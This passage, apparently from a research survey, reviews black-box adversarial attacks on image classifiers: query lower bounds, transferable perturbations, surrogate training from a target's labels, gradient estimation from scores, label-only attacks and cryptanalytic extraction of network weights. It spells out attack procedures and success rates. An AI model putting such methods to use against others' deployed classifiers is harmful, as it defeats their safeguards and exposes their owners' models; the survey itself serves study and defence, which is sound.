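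Głuch and Urbanke's attacker knows the task, including the correct label of every input, the distribution of the data and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Only the training examples and any random numbers used in training are secret. If the algorithm uses no random numbers, an attacker who obtained the training examples could run it on them to get an exact copy of the target, without making any queries.

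This generous assumption affects the two worked cases differently. An attacker who knows less needs at least as many queries, so the minimum of 10 still holds. The attack without queries, however, depends on finding the one rule that defeats 99% of the possible classifiers, and an attacker who didn't know the learning algorithm or the data might be unable to find it.

The value of p depends on how much the possible classifiers differ. Głuch and Urbanke illustrate this with points on two parallel line segments, one for each label. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new point the label of the closest training example. The shape of its boundary between the segments depends on where the training examples fall, and knowing one stretch of it reveals little about the next. They proved that an attacker who wants a large enough share of the maximum damage needs a number of queries that grows at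 least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier trained on the same points has a straight boundary. Głuch and Urbanke expect that an attacker could find two points on it by repeated halving and draw the line through them, however many training examples the developers had used.

They also proved that, for some learning algorithms, better accuracy raises the minimum number of queries. The main condition is that the errors fall in different places for different training sets, so that no input near the data is much more likely to be misclassified than average. The increase is small. Suppose a classifier gets one ordinary input in a million wrong, and no input within the attacker's reach has a higher chance than that of being misclassified. If a white-box attacker could cause errors on half of all inputs, the bound is log₂(0.5 / 0.000003), or about 17.3, which means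 18 queries. Halving the error rate would add one more. A customer of an online classifier could send 18 queries in a minute, though an attack may need more.

### Perturbations that two classifiers share

One rule can defeat most possible classifiers only if they share weaknesses. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that, under certain conditions, any two accurate classifiers share such weaknesses.

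They assume that the data come from a generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. Each number follows the standard bell curve. The generator has to be smooth, so that a small change in the latent vector makes only a small change in the picture. A function ω bounds this change, so that two latent vectors a distance t apart give pictures at most ω(t) apart. Its inverse, ω⁻¹(η), is how far one can move in the latent space while changing the picture by no more than η.

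There are two further conditions. The classifiers may give different labels to at most a share δ of the pictures, which is true, for example, if each has an error rate of at most δ/2. And no class may be too large: the share of pictures in any one class, plus δ, must not exceed one half. For a randomly generated picture, the probability that a single change of size η or less alters the labels given by both classifiers is then at least

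1 − √(π/2) · e^(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ.

If the budget η allows a latent distance of 3, and the classifiers disagree on 2% of pictures, this comes to

1 − 1.253 × 0.0111 − 0.04 ≈ 0.946.

At least 94.6% of pictures therefore have a perturbation that works on both classifiers. This holds for any type of classifier, however the developers trained it.

The proof uses a property of bell curves in many dimensions. If a region of the latent space contains half of the probability, then enlarging it to include every point within a distance of 3 raises its share to at least 99.8%. Since no class is too large, the pictures that neither classifier labels "cat" make up at least half of the total. Nearly all the others must therefore lie within a latent distance of 3 of one of these, and moving from a cat to such a neighbour changes both labels.

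This argument does not guarantee that a person would still see a cat. The neighbouring picture could show a real dog, and then both classifiers would be right to change their labels. The theorem is about adversarial examples only if η is small compared with the picture, which depends on the generator. If a generator never stretches distances, and its pictures are on average as large as their latent vectors (measured by vector length), then a latent distance of 3 changes a picture by at most about 30% of its typical size with 100 latent numbers, and by at most about 3% with 10,000. A person would probably notice a 30% change and might miss a 3% one.

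Fawzi and colleagues tested a companion theorem, about perturbations for a single classifier, using generators with 100 latent numbers. For photographs of house numbers, the theorem guaranteed that changes of at most 36% of a picture's size could alter the label of a quarter of the pictures. On three real networks, changes of only 0.4% to 1.4% were enough. For a collection of small colour photographs, the theorem's limit was 10%, but changes of 0.02% to 0.2% were enough. The networks were so much more fragile than the theorem requires that the theorem for two classifiers, which rests on the same fact about bell curves, probably can't account for the very small perturbations that transfer in practice.

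The bigger problem for an attacker is that the theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker with one of the two classifiers can find many changes that fool it, but can't tell which of them would also fool the other. Fawzi and colleagues write that attackers could "in principle" fool different classifiers with one perturbation that doesn't depend on the classifier, but their proof only shows that a perturbation exists for a given pair of classifiers.

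*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transfer, gives a bound closer to the attacker's situation. It is a lower bound on the probability that a particular attack made on a surrogate also works on the target. In simplified form, the bound is C − k√(1 − S), where S measures how similar the two models' gradients are. S is 1 if the gradients point the same way for every input, and falls to 0 if they are at right angles for some input. C and k depend on properties of each model separately, such as its accuracy and how abruptly its gradient changes from one input to the next. The paper also proves that transfer must be rare between two models whose gradients change gradually and are at right angles to each other. An attacker can calculate the surrogate's gradient but not the target's, so they need some other reason to think that the two are similar.

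### Preparing for a whole class of targets

The attacker can instead prepare for every target that seems possible. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this approach. The attacker makes no queries but knows a class of models that includes the target, such as all networks of a certain design. The attacker also has the labelled inputs to be altered, data similar to the target's training data, and the means to train a classifier from the class.

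The attacker uses these to play a game at home. One program, the generator, alters inputs within the budget, and a practice classifier tries to label the altered inputs correctly. The generator's score is the classifier's average loss, so the two have opposite aims:

max over generators g, min over classifiers f, of the average loss of f on inputs altered by g.

Training alternates between the generator and the practice classifier. Whenever the practice classifier learns to classify the current alterations correctly, the generator has to find more effective ones. If the game reaches an equilibrium, no classifier in the class, including the unknown target, has a lower average loss on the alterations than the practice classifier.

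For linear classifiers with two labels, Bose and colleagues solved the game exactly. The best generator changes every feature by the full budget, using one pattern of increases and decreases for all inputs with the first label and the opposite pattern for all inputs with the second. This moves the averages of the two groups closer together, which hurts any linear classifier that relies on the difference between them. The attacker takes the pattern from the linear classifier that best resists such changes, and doesn't need the target's weights.

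Bose and colleagues proved that, for any given set of altered inputs, the loss the attacker can count on never increases as the class of possible targets grows. If the class includes every function, the target could be a lookup table that contains every altered picture with its correct label. No alteration can fool that target, unless the altered picture could equally have started as a cat or a dog and the correct label is itself a guess. An attacker who rules out no possible target therefore has no guarantee of fooling a classifier with inputs that a person could still label, but could still succeed against a real target that is weaker than the lookup table.

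An attacker who knows only that the target is a DenseNet, a common design for image networks, already knows that it is an image classifier and which family of designs it belongs to. The attacker in Bose and colleagues' work also has suitable data, yet they describe this as "almost no knowledge at all". They found that attacks were strongest when the practice classifier was also trained to do well on ordinary inputs. Even assuming that the target classifies ordinary inputs well helps the attacker, because it rules out many possible targets.

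The theorem that guarantees an equilibrium requires that the average of any two classifiers in the class also be in the class. This holds for linear classifiers but not for neural networks of a fixed design, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Bose and colleagues treat their networks as an approximation.

### Either an attack or a defence

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) uses a similar game but assumes much less about the target's design. (Gluch also co-wrote the paper on query complexity, under the spelling Głuch.) The target can be any program up to a certain size, measured in logic gates, which roughly corresponds to running time. The main result in the 2026 version concerns two things a classification task might have.

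A transferable attack is a program that sends inputs without having seen any model and meets two requirements. First, every defender up to a given size must get a substantial share of the inputs wrong. Second, defenders may flag inputs as suspicious, and they must flag the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones. Without the second requirement, an attacker could just send inputs unlike anything in the training data.

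An adversarial defence is a program that trains a classifier with few errors on natural inputs and publishes it with a rule for flagging inputs. Attackers up to a given size can study both before sending any inputs. For every such attacker, either the classifier must label most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

A transferable attack exists for an artificial task based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each natural input contains the public key, a 0 or 1 in plain text, and an encrypted copy of the same digit. The correct label is the encrypted digit, so a classifier can label every natural input correctly by reading the plain digit. The attacker copies the public key from any example, encrypts a random digit, and puts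 another random digit in plain text beside it. Nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell such an input from a natural one, or guess its label with more than about 50% accuracy. The attacker never sees the classifier, and the defender could not prevent the attack by choosing a different one.

Gluch and colleagues also describe a task that can be defended. The inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is 1 at or above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. The defender collects labelled examples, publishes a threshold that fits them, and flags every number between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. The published classifier can be wrong only on flagged numbers, and natural inputs are rarely flagged. This defence works against attackers of any size, even though they can read the classifier.

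The main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of the two, provided that one side has roughly the square of the other side's resources. More precisely, for any size S, if a program of size around √S can learn the task, then at least one of these exists:

- a transferable attack of size about S that works against all defenders of size below about √S
- an adversarial defence of size about S that withstands all attackers of size below about √S.

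If S is a trillion gates, for instance, √S is a million.

The proof sets up a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. The defender scores by labelling an input correctly and by telling attacks from natural inputs. A classical theorem of game theory gives each side a best mixed strategy, which is a random choice among its programs. A later result shows that a mixture of about √S programs is nearly as good. Each program has size about √S, so the mixture has size about S, which explains the square. If the game favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is the transferable attack.

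If the game favours the defender, the defender trains an ordinary classifier, publishes it and keeps the mixture as a check. A secret coin toss decides whether the rule flags inputs that the mixture marks as suspicious or inputs that the mixture and the published classifier label differently. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, because every input has only one correct label.

The theorem implies that if a task has a transferable attack, hiding the model will not stop it, because the attacker never needed to see a model. If the task has an adversarial defence, developers can publish the model safely. Gluch and colleagues call this good news either way, because a defender with those resources either has a defence or knows that trying harder is pointless.

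However, the large advantage belongs to the attacker in the first case and to the defender in the second. When the two sides have similar resources, the theorem implies nothing, and hiding the model might make a difference. It is an open question whether a classification task can lack both an attack and a defence when the advantage is less than quadratic. The theorem also does not establish whether a particular task has an attack or a defence, and its proof gives no practical way to find the winning mixture.

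In the proof, the defender keeps the training examples, the random numbers and the result of the coin toss private. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker also had no access to the training examples or the random numbers.

The sender of a transferable attack also has some knowledge, because both sides know the task in general terms and can draw as many correctly labelled examples as their size allows. Under many definitions, this alone makes the attacker gray-box. The only information the attacker needs about the target is an upper limit on its size, but the attacker would also need a source of labelled data as good as the developers' own.

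The guarantees are numerically weak. Gluch and colleagues give an example in which a learner can usually achieve an error rate below 1% on natural inputs, and the transferable attack only has to cause errors on 10% of its inputs. The adversarial defence may still get almost 25% of an attacker's inputs wrong, or flag them at a rate that differs from the natural one by as little as 0.005 percentage points. A defender would need an enormous number of inputs to notice such a difference. The sizes S and √S also leave out constant factors, which could be large. The theorem guarantees only that either the attack or the defence works for roughly half of all input lengths.

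The theorem also has no perturbation budget, so the attacker may send any input, as long as defenders cannot tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones. An untouched photograph that all small classifiers mislabel would qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether an attacker can fool an unseen classifier by slightly changing a particular picture, which is what most research on adversarial examples is about.

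The result also covers only classification. In a generative task, such as writing a summary, an input can have many valid answers, so a disagreement between two programs no longer proves that one of them is wrong. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. The construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Each input records the progress of a long step-by-step calculation, sometimes in encrypted form, and a valid answer must take the calculation further. An attacker can feed a published model its own answers until it fails, then encrypt the input that made it fail and send that. A defender who can keep calculating after the input arrives continues from where the input stops. The defender succeeds through this extra computation and needs no secret.

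## Laboratory experiments in which the attacker can query the model

An attacker who can query a classifier can make up for missing knowledge by studying its answers. Głuch and Urbanke's theorem sets a minimum number of queries for finding one rule that works on many inputs. Experimenters more often count the queries needed to fool the classifier on a single picture, or to train a surrogate model that the attacker can then use on any number of pictures. Their counts range from five to several million. They depend on what the classifier returns, whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and what the attacker has before the first query.

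### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues showed how an attacker can train a surrogate with labels from the target itself:

1. The attacker collects a very small set of typical inputs.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task. For images, this is usually a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture.
3. The attacker sends the inputs to the target and records the labels.
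4. The attacker trains the surrogate on these labelled inputs.
5. The attacker makes a new input from each existing one and returns to step 3 with the larger set.

The new inputs in step 5 come from the surrogate's gradient. If the target labelled an image x as a "7", the new image is

x + λ · sign(gradient of the surrogate's score for "7"),

where λ is a small step, usually 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The surrogate's score changes quickly in this direction, so the attacker can expect to learn more from a label there than from a label for a random image. Each round doubles the set, and 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method to the finished surrogate and relies on transfer.

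The attacker needs the small starting set. Querying every possible input is infeasible because even if each pixel of a 28 × 28 image could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images. As noted earlier, the surrogate learned nothing from random noise.

Papernot and colleagues first tried the attack on MetaMind, a service that trained neural networks for its users. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and 36 hours later had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose architecture and training algorithm they could not see. They then trained a surrogate, starting from 150 other MNIST digits, that reached only 81.20% accuracy. Even so, the target mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using the surrogate.

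The starting digits came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers wrote 100 digits themselves on a laptop's trackpad and used those as the starting digits instead. The new surrogate correctly classified only 67.00% of the MNIST test digits, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it fooled the target. The attacker therefore did not need any of the target's data, but did have to know what handwritten digits look like.

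They repeated the attack on classifiers that they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, both with about 92% accuracy. This time the surrogate was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that returns confidences. After 800 queries, Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. The attacker made 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate, so the attack needed less than one query for every ten examples. The researchers learned from Amazon's documentation that its model was also a logistic regression, but they never found out what kind of model Google used.

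These percentages count all errors, including any the targets would have made without the attack, but the targets made so few mistakes on unaltered digits that such errors can explain only a small part of the percentages. A bigger reservation is that the attack could change each pixel by 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white, though Papernot and colleagues report that people could still read the digits.

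All three hosted models also belonged to the researchers' own accounts. They had uploaded the training data, so they knew the task, the image format and the meaning of every label, and only the models' internals were hidden from them. An outsider attacking someone else's classifier might first have to work out the task, the format and the labels.

Transfer rates varied more with the surrogate's architecture than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they describe its impact as limited. Against a digit classifier they trained themselves, nine surrogate architectures achieved rates between 43.48% and 75.74%, and the best one was a copy of the target's. Removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. With larger perturbations, the other architectures' rates levelled off between 72% and 80%. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the target's architecture, but benefits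 from knowing which designs suit images.

In one case, a surrogate's gradients were more useful to the attacker than the target's own. Papernot and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled it 10.12% of the time when they used the classifier's own gradients, and 38.54% of the time when they used a surrogate's. They attribute this to gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients near ordinary inputs uninformative without making the classifier resistant to larger changes. When they raised the training budget to 0.3 to match the attack, the surrogate attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time.

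### Estimating gradients from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure its gradient directly and does not need a surrogate. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.50. The attacker sends a copy of the picture with that pixel at 0.51 and another with it at 0.49, and the target's confidence in "cat" is 0.903 for the brighter copy and 0.897 for the darker one. The estimated slope is

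(0.903 − 0.897) / (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.3,

so darkening the pixel by 0.04 should lower the confidence by about 0.012. Mathematicians call this a two-sided finite difference.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this method in their attack, *ZOO*, and calculated how long it would take against Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. A colour image for this network has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. At two queries per value, estimating the full gradient once takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds per query. The gradient has to be estimated again each time the picture changes, and an attack that aims for a particular wrong label can take hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the slope for only a few values before each update, and prioritised the pixels that seemed most important.

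Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, saved far more queries by changing all the pixels at once. Their attacker generates a pattern of random noise u, adds a little of it to the picture for one query, and subtracts the same amount for another. If the score for the wanted label is higher after adding the pattern, the pattern points partly along the gradient. If the score is lower, the pattern points partly the opposite way. The attacker repeats this with n patterns and averages them, each weighted by the difference it made:

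estimated gradient = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here P is the score for the wanted label and σ sets how much noise the attacker adds. A few patterns give only a rough estimate, but that is often sufficient. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacks in earlier experiments succeeded more than 70% of the time with correct signs for only the 20% to 30% of values where the gradient is largest.

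Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05 per value. They chose a random wrong label for each picture and counted only that label as a success. They also tested how the cost rises as the target returns less:

| What a query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

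With all the scores, a typical attack took about 2% of the queries that Chen and colleagues had calculated for one full gradient.

When the target returns only the top label and its score, the attacker needs a picture that the target already gives the desired label. Suppose the picture shows a panda and the attacker wants the label "gibbon". The target returns "panda" and its score, so the attacker learns nothing about the score for "gibbon". Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a picture of a gibbon and move it towards the panda in small steps, using estimated gradients between steps to keep "gibbon" as the top label.

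When the target returns a label but no score, the attacker makes a substitute score by adding random noise to many copies of the current picture and counting how many are still labeled "gibbon". If the count is 60 out of 100, and rises to 66 out of 100 after a small change to the picture, the change probably helped. Each substitute score in this example takes 100 queries, which helps explain the jump to 2.7 million.

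### Attacks that use only labels

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a label-only attack that works without imitating scores. The attacker starts from an input that the model already labels wrongly, however different it looks from the original picture. Each try consists of a random step that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small step towards it. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new position, and otherwise goes back and tries again. The picture gradually comes to look like the original while the label stays wrong. On three ImageNet networks, the perturbations were smaller than those of two well-known white-box attacks and slightly larger than those of a third.

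The starting input depends on the attacker's aim. If any wrong label will do, Brendel and colleagues draw random pixel values until the target labels the noise differently from the original image. If the attacker wants a particular label, the attack starts from an input that already has that label.

Noise was useless for training a surrogate, but this attack only needs it to get a different label. So in principle, an attacker who will accept any error needs to know almost nothing about the task. The labels could be meaningless codes like "17" and "42", since the attacker only has to notice when the code changes. The attacker would still need an input to alter, the format the classifier accepts, and some way to judge whether the altered input still serves its purpose. This is an inference from how the method works, since Brendel and colleagues did not test an attacker who didn't know the task.

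Label-only attacks used to require many queries. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), they often take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, so a defender can look for such a series.

Newer methods use fewer queries by searching for a pattern of pluses and minuses, like the one in the fast gradient sign method. The attacker picks a pattern, shifts every pixel up or down to match its sign, and uses repeated halving to find how large a shift flips the label. Then the attacker reverses the signs in one block of pixels and keeps the reversal if a smaller shift is now enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* improves the starting pattern by building it from the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which requires no queries. With a budget of 0.05, the attack changed the labels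 of 92% of 200 ImageNet pictures within 500 queries. A variant succeeded on 20.5% within five queries and 37% within ten, but the researchers had chosen its block size because it worked best on average. An attacker facing an unfamiliar target would have to find a good size first.

This attacker uses general knowledge about how image classifiers respond to coarse and fine patterns instead of knowledge about the target. The low query counts also apply only when the attacker accepts any wrong label.

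Getting the model to give one particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the attacker's example images help. It took the sign pattern that leads from an ordinary picture towards another image and checked whether changes of any size along it produced the wanted label. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, this worked for 10.1% of patterns when the other image had the wanted label and for 0.5% when it had a different one. On CIFAR-10, which has small pictures and ten labels, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%. A suitable example therefore gave a larger relative gain on the dataset with more labels, raising the success rate about 20 times on ImageNet and 1.8 times on CIFAR-10.

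The full attack's success also depended on how many example images the attacker had. Within 5,000 queries on ImageNet, it succeeded on 40.2% of pictures when the attacker had one image with the wanted label, and on 77.4% with thirty. An older method that starts without such an image failed on all 1,000 pictures. The perturbation budget was 0.2, four times that of Ilyas and colleagues, so the rates are not comparable with theirs. Yuan and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and one example image. The success rate was 81.0% on an ordinary model and 5.7% on one trained with adversarial examples.

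### How much scores and surrogates are worth

Returning less information may not stop attackers. In the earlier comparison by Suya and colleagues, a label-only attack called SignFlip mostly did better than two attacks that also used the top label's score. Those two were the method of Ilyas and colleagues and an adaptation of Square Attack, an efficient random search that normally uses all the scores. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong label and could make up to 100,000 queries.

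Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks that used the full set of scores almost always succeeded. A provider can therefore make attacks considerably harder by no longer returning the full set. If the provider still returns one score, removing it as well may do little against current methods.

Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues gave the attacker four surrogate models as well as the target's full scores. The attacker first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates and ran Square Attack only on the pictures for which transfer failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, and every attack still succeeded. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and likewise found that score-based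 attacks with surrogates used queries more efficiently. It also found that pictures far from the boundary between labels took more queries, so an average can hide large differences between pictures.

### Recovering the model from its answers

Some researchers use queries to recover the model itself. The most demanding goal is to build a copy that returns the same scores as the target for every possible input. Researchers did this for logistic regression in 2016 and for networks with one or two hidden layers in 2020. At a cryptography conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that the problem resembles codebreaking and presented a method for networks with more layers.

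The method exploits the behavior of a common type of neuron, the ReLU. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore consists of straight stretches that meet at kinks, where some neuron's sum is exactly zero. The attacker searches for these kinks and measures how sharply the output bends at each one.

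Take a network with a single neuron that outputs max(0, 2a − b) and ignores a third input, c. At a kink x, the attacker makes a small step δ in both directions and computes

F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x),

where F is the network's output. On a straight stretch the result is zero. At the kink, a step of 0.1 in a gives 0.2, the same step in b gives 0.1, and in c it gives 0. The weights of a, b and c therefore have sizes in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0. Stepping in a and b together gives 0.1, whereas two weights of the same sign would give 0.3, so their signs must be opposite.

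Earlier methods for extracting convolutional networks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. A convolutional neuron is connected only to a small square of the picture, so most of its recovered weights are zero. The nonzero weights mark the square, and its width is the size of the filter. The distance between neighbouring squares shows how far the filter moves at each step, and similar clues reveal the rest of the layer's design.

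Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture exactly in every test, whether the target returned full scores or only labels. For a network with two convolutional layers, recovering everything from the scores took about 1.46 million queries and under three minutes. About 214,000 of those queries were enough to determine the architecture. With labels alone, the attacker looks for kinks that lie on the boundary between two labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also addresses recovering a whole network from labels. Kurian and Aysu proposed a training method named Train to Defend, which they called the first defence against this kind of extraction. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents an attack that breaks it.

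These results are compatible with Ashby's point that an experimenter cannot determine a mechanism from behaviour alone, because Liu and colleagues also assume that the target belongs to a known family, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones and ReLU neurons throughout. Within that family, behaviour narrows the possibilities enough to build an equivalent network. An attacker who did not know the family would have to guess it and check whether the copy's answers matched.

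The networks in these tests were also tiny by current standards. One was a variant of LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits. The search for kinks also requires precisely chosen inputs, and a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round the pixel values, which might interfere with the search. For larger models, attackers can settle for an approximate copy, but this can also take many queries. Suya and colleagues mention a method that doesn't require the attacker to have any data but needs at least four million queries to copy a model trained on CIFAR-10.

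An attacker who builds an exact copy of a model, learning about its parameters only from its answers, can compute the same gradients as someone with white-box access, so the model is no longer a black box. Most attackers don't need an exact copy. Suya and colleagues point out that just identifying the target's architecture or model family can make attacks more successful. The best label-only attacks fool large image classifiers within a few hundred queries, while most of the model remains unknown.

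## Laboratory experiments in which the attacker cannot query the model

An attacker who cannot query the target may still have a public model, a few relevant pictures, or general knowledge about image classifiers. Researchers have tested attackers with each of these, mostly against networks trained on ImageNet. They usually let the attacker change each pixel by a large amount. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the most common limits are 0.063 (16 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file) and 0.1 (about 25 steps).

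### A public model trained on the same data

Many developers train on public datasets, and an attacker can often download another model trained on the same data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The attacks in the table below used the gradients of one surrogate, ResNet-50, to alter 1,000 pictures with a budget of 0.063. Any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each network mislabelled.

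| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the picture in one step, and I-FGSM repeats it in ten small steps. I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time and FGSM only about half the time, but FGSM works better on the other three networks. This is probably because the repeated steps overfit the picture to peculiarities of the surrogate, much as a model can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones.

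Attacks that transfer better are designed to avoid this. MI-FGSM carries part of each step's direction over into the next, so one unusual gradient has less influence. VMI-FGSM also takes gradients at points near the picture and uses them to correct each step. GRA, a later attack, also changes how the gradient is calculated. Other attacks alter the picture instead. DI, for example, randomly resizes and pads it before each gradient calculation, which favours changes that still work after such alterations.

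An attack's success still depends on the target's design. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, whereas ViT is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares them. Even GRA fooled ViT less than half the time.

The same measure is less informative for defended networks. One network trained on adversarial examples mislabelled 39.7% of the pictures from I-FGSM and 49.7% of those from GRA. I-FGSM fooled the undefended ViT only 7.5% of the time, so the defended network would probably have made many of its errors without the attack.

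An attacker without feedback also has trouble knowing when to stop. When Suya and colleagues ran one attack longer, its success rate at producing a particular wrong label rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The surrogates had given that label almost from the start, so an attacker could not have told from them that continuing would help. In attacks where any wrong label counted, success against a target trained on adversarial examples peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising.

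### A re-evaluation of transfer attacks

Some of the apparent progress in transfer attacks comes from unfair comparisons. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and judged only half of the earlier comparisons fair.

The clearest example is DI, a 2019 attack that alters the picture before each gradient calculation. Several later attacks do the same, but their inventors used several altered copies at each step for their own attacks and only one for DI. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies, DI beat all the later ones, so an attacker would have gained little from work on this technique published after 2019.

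Zhao and colleagues also found that a defence can do well against white-box attacks but badly against transfer attacks. DiffPure, which is designed to remove perturbations from a picture before classification, had excellent results in white-box tests but was vulnerable to transfer attacks whose perturbations contain meaningful shapes, even within the budget it was said to withstand.

However, better transfer usually came with more visible changes. By five measures of visibility, almost all the transfer attacks altered pictures more noticeably than a standard white-box attack with the same budget. The attacks also left patterns distinctive enough for a classifier to identify which attack had produced an image. This might help a defender trace an attack, and it means an attacker would care about more than the success rate at a fixed budget.

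These tests all have the overlap in training data that Jalwana and colleagues objected to.

### A public model trained on other data

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several attacks that used ImageNet networks as surrogates. The targets were nine more specialised classifiers, which identified bird species, car models or types of aircraft. The budget was 0.039, smaller than in the tests above.

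An attack called BIA did best. It trains a generator on ImageNet pictures to alter images in ways that disrupt the surrogate's early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Edges and textures are useful for recognising almost anything, so a bird classifier's early layers probably resemble those of a network trained on other objects. On average, BIA fooled the targets 35.50% of the time with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 48.05% with ResNet-152.

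Natural errors can explain only a small part of these rates. The weakest attack in the comparison scored 5.64% with VGG-19, and natural errors would have raised its score as well.

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González point out in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) that developers often reuse the early layers of an ImageNet network when they build a classifier for another task. Weaknesses in those layers carry over to the new classifier. An attacker who downloads a popular network as a surrogate may therefore have part of the target without knowing it.

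*Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the reverse direction, using a surrogate trained on STL-10, a dataset with only ten labels, to attack seven ImageNet networks. With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced the targets' average accuracy from 66.99% to 15.96%. STL-10's creators took its pictures from ImageNet, although the paper presents them as data from a different distribution. The test therefore shows that a surrogate needs only a few of the target's labels, but it provides little evidence about surrogates trained on unrelated pictures.

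### A handful of pictures and no model

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) gave the attacker no trained model and at most twenty pictures from two classes, including the picture to be altered. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures mostly memorises them, and its gradients don't help much in attacking other networks.

Li and colleagues instead trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. In their best version, the network must output the same example cat for every cat picture and the same example dog for every dog picture, so it has to learn what distinguishes the two classes. The attacker then alters a picture of a cat so that the output moves away from the example cat and towards the example dog.

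They tested the method on 5,000 pictures and eight ImageNet networks, with a budget of 0.1:

| How the attacker trained the surrogate | Targets' average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.29% |
| Auto-encoder that rebuilds its own input, 20 pictures | 57.78% |
| Auto-encoder that outputs class examples, 20 pictures | 31.26% |
| Ordinary classifier, 1.2 million ImageNet pictures | 36.26% |

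The attackers in the first three rows have the same pictures, so the large differences in their results come entirely from the training method. The last row understates what an attacker with all the data could achieve, because Li and colleagues attacked the fully trained surrogate with I-FGSM, which transfers poorly.

Sun and colleagues allowed 1,000 pictures, about one for each ImageNet label, and trained an ordinary network on them. Its later layers were poor, but they reasoned that its early layers would still resemble the target's, because a network can learn to detect edges and textures from few examples. Their attack therefore uses only the early layers:

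1. The attacker picks a second picture with a different label.
2. The attacker alters the first picture so that the early layers respond to it much as they do to the second.
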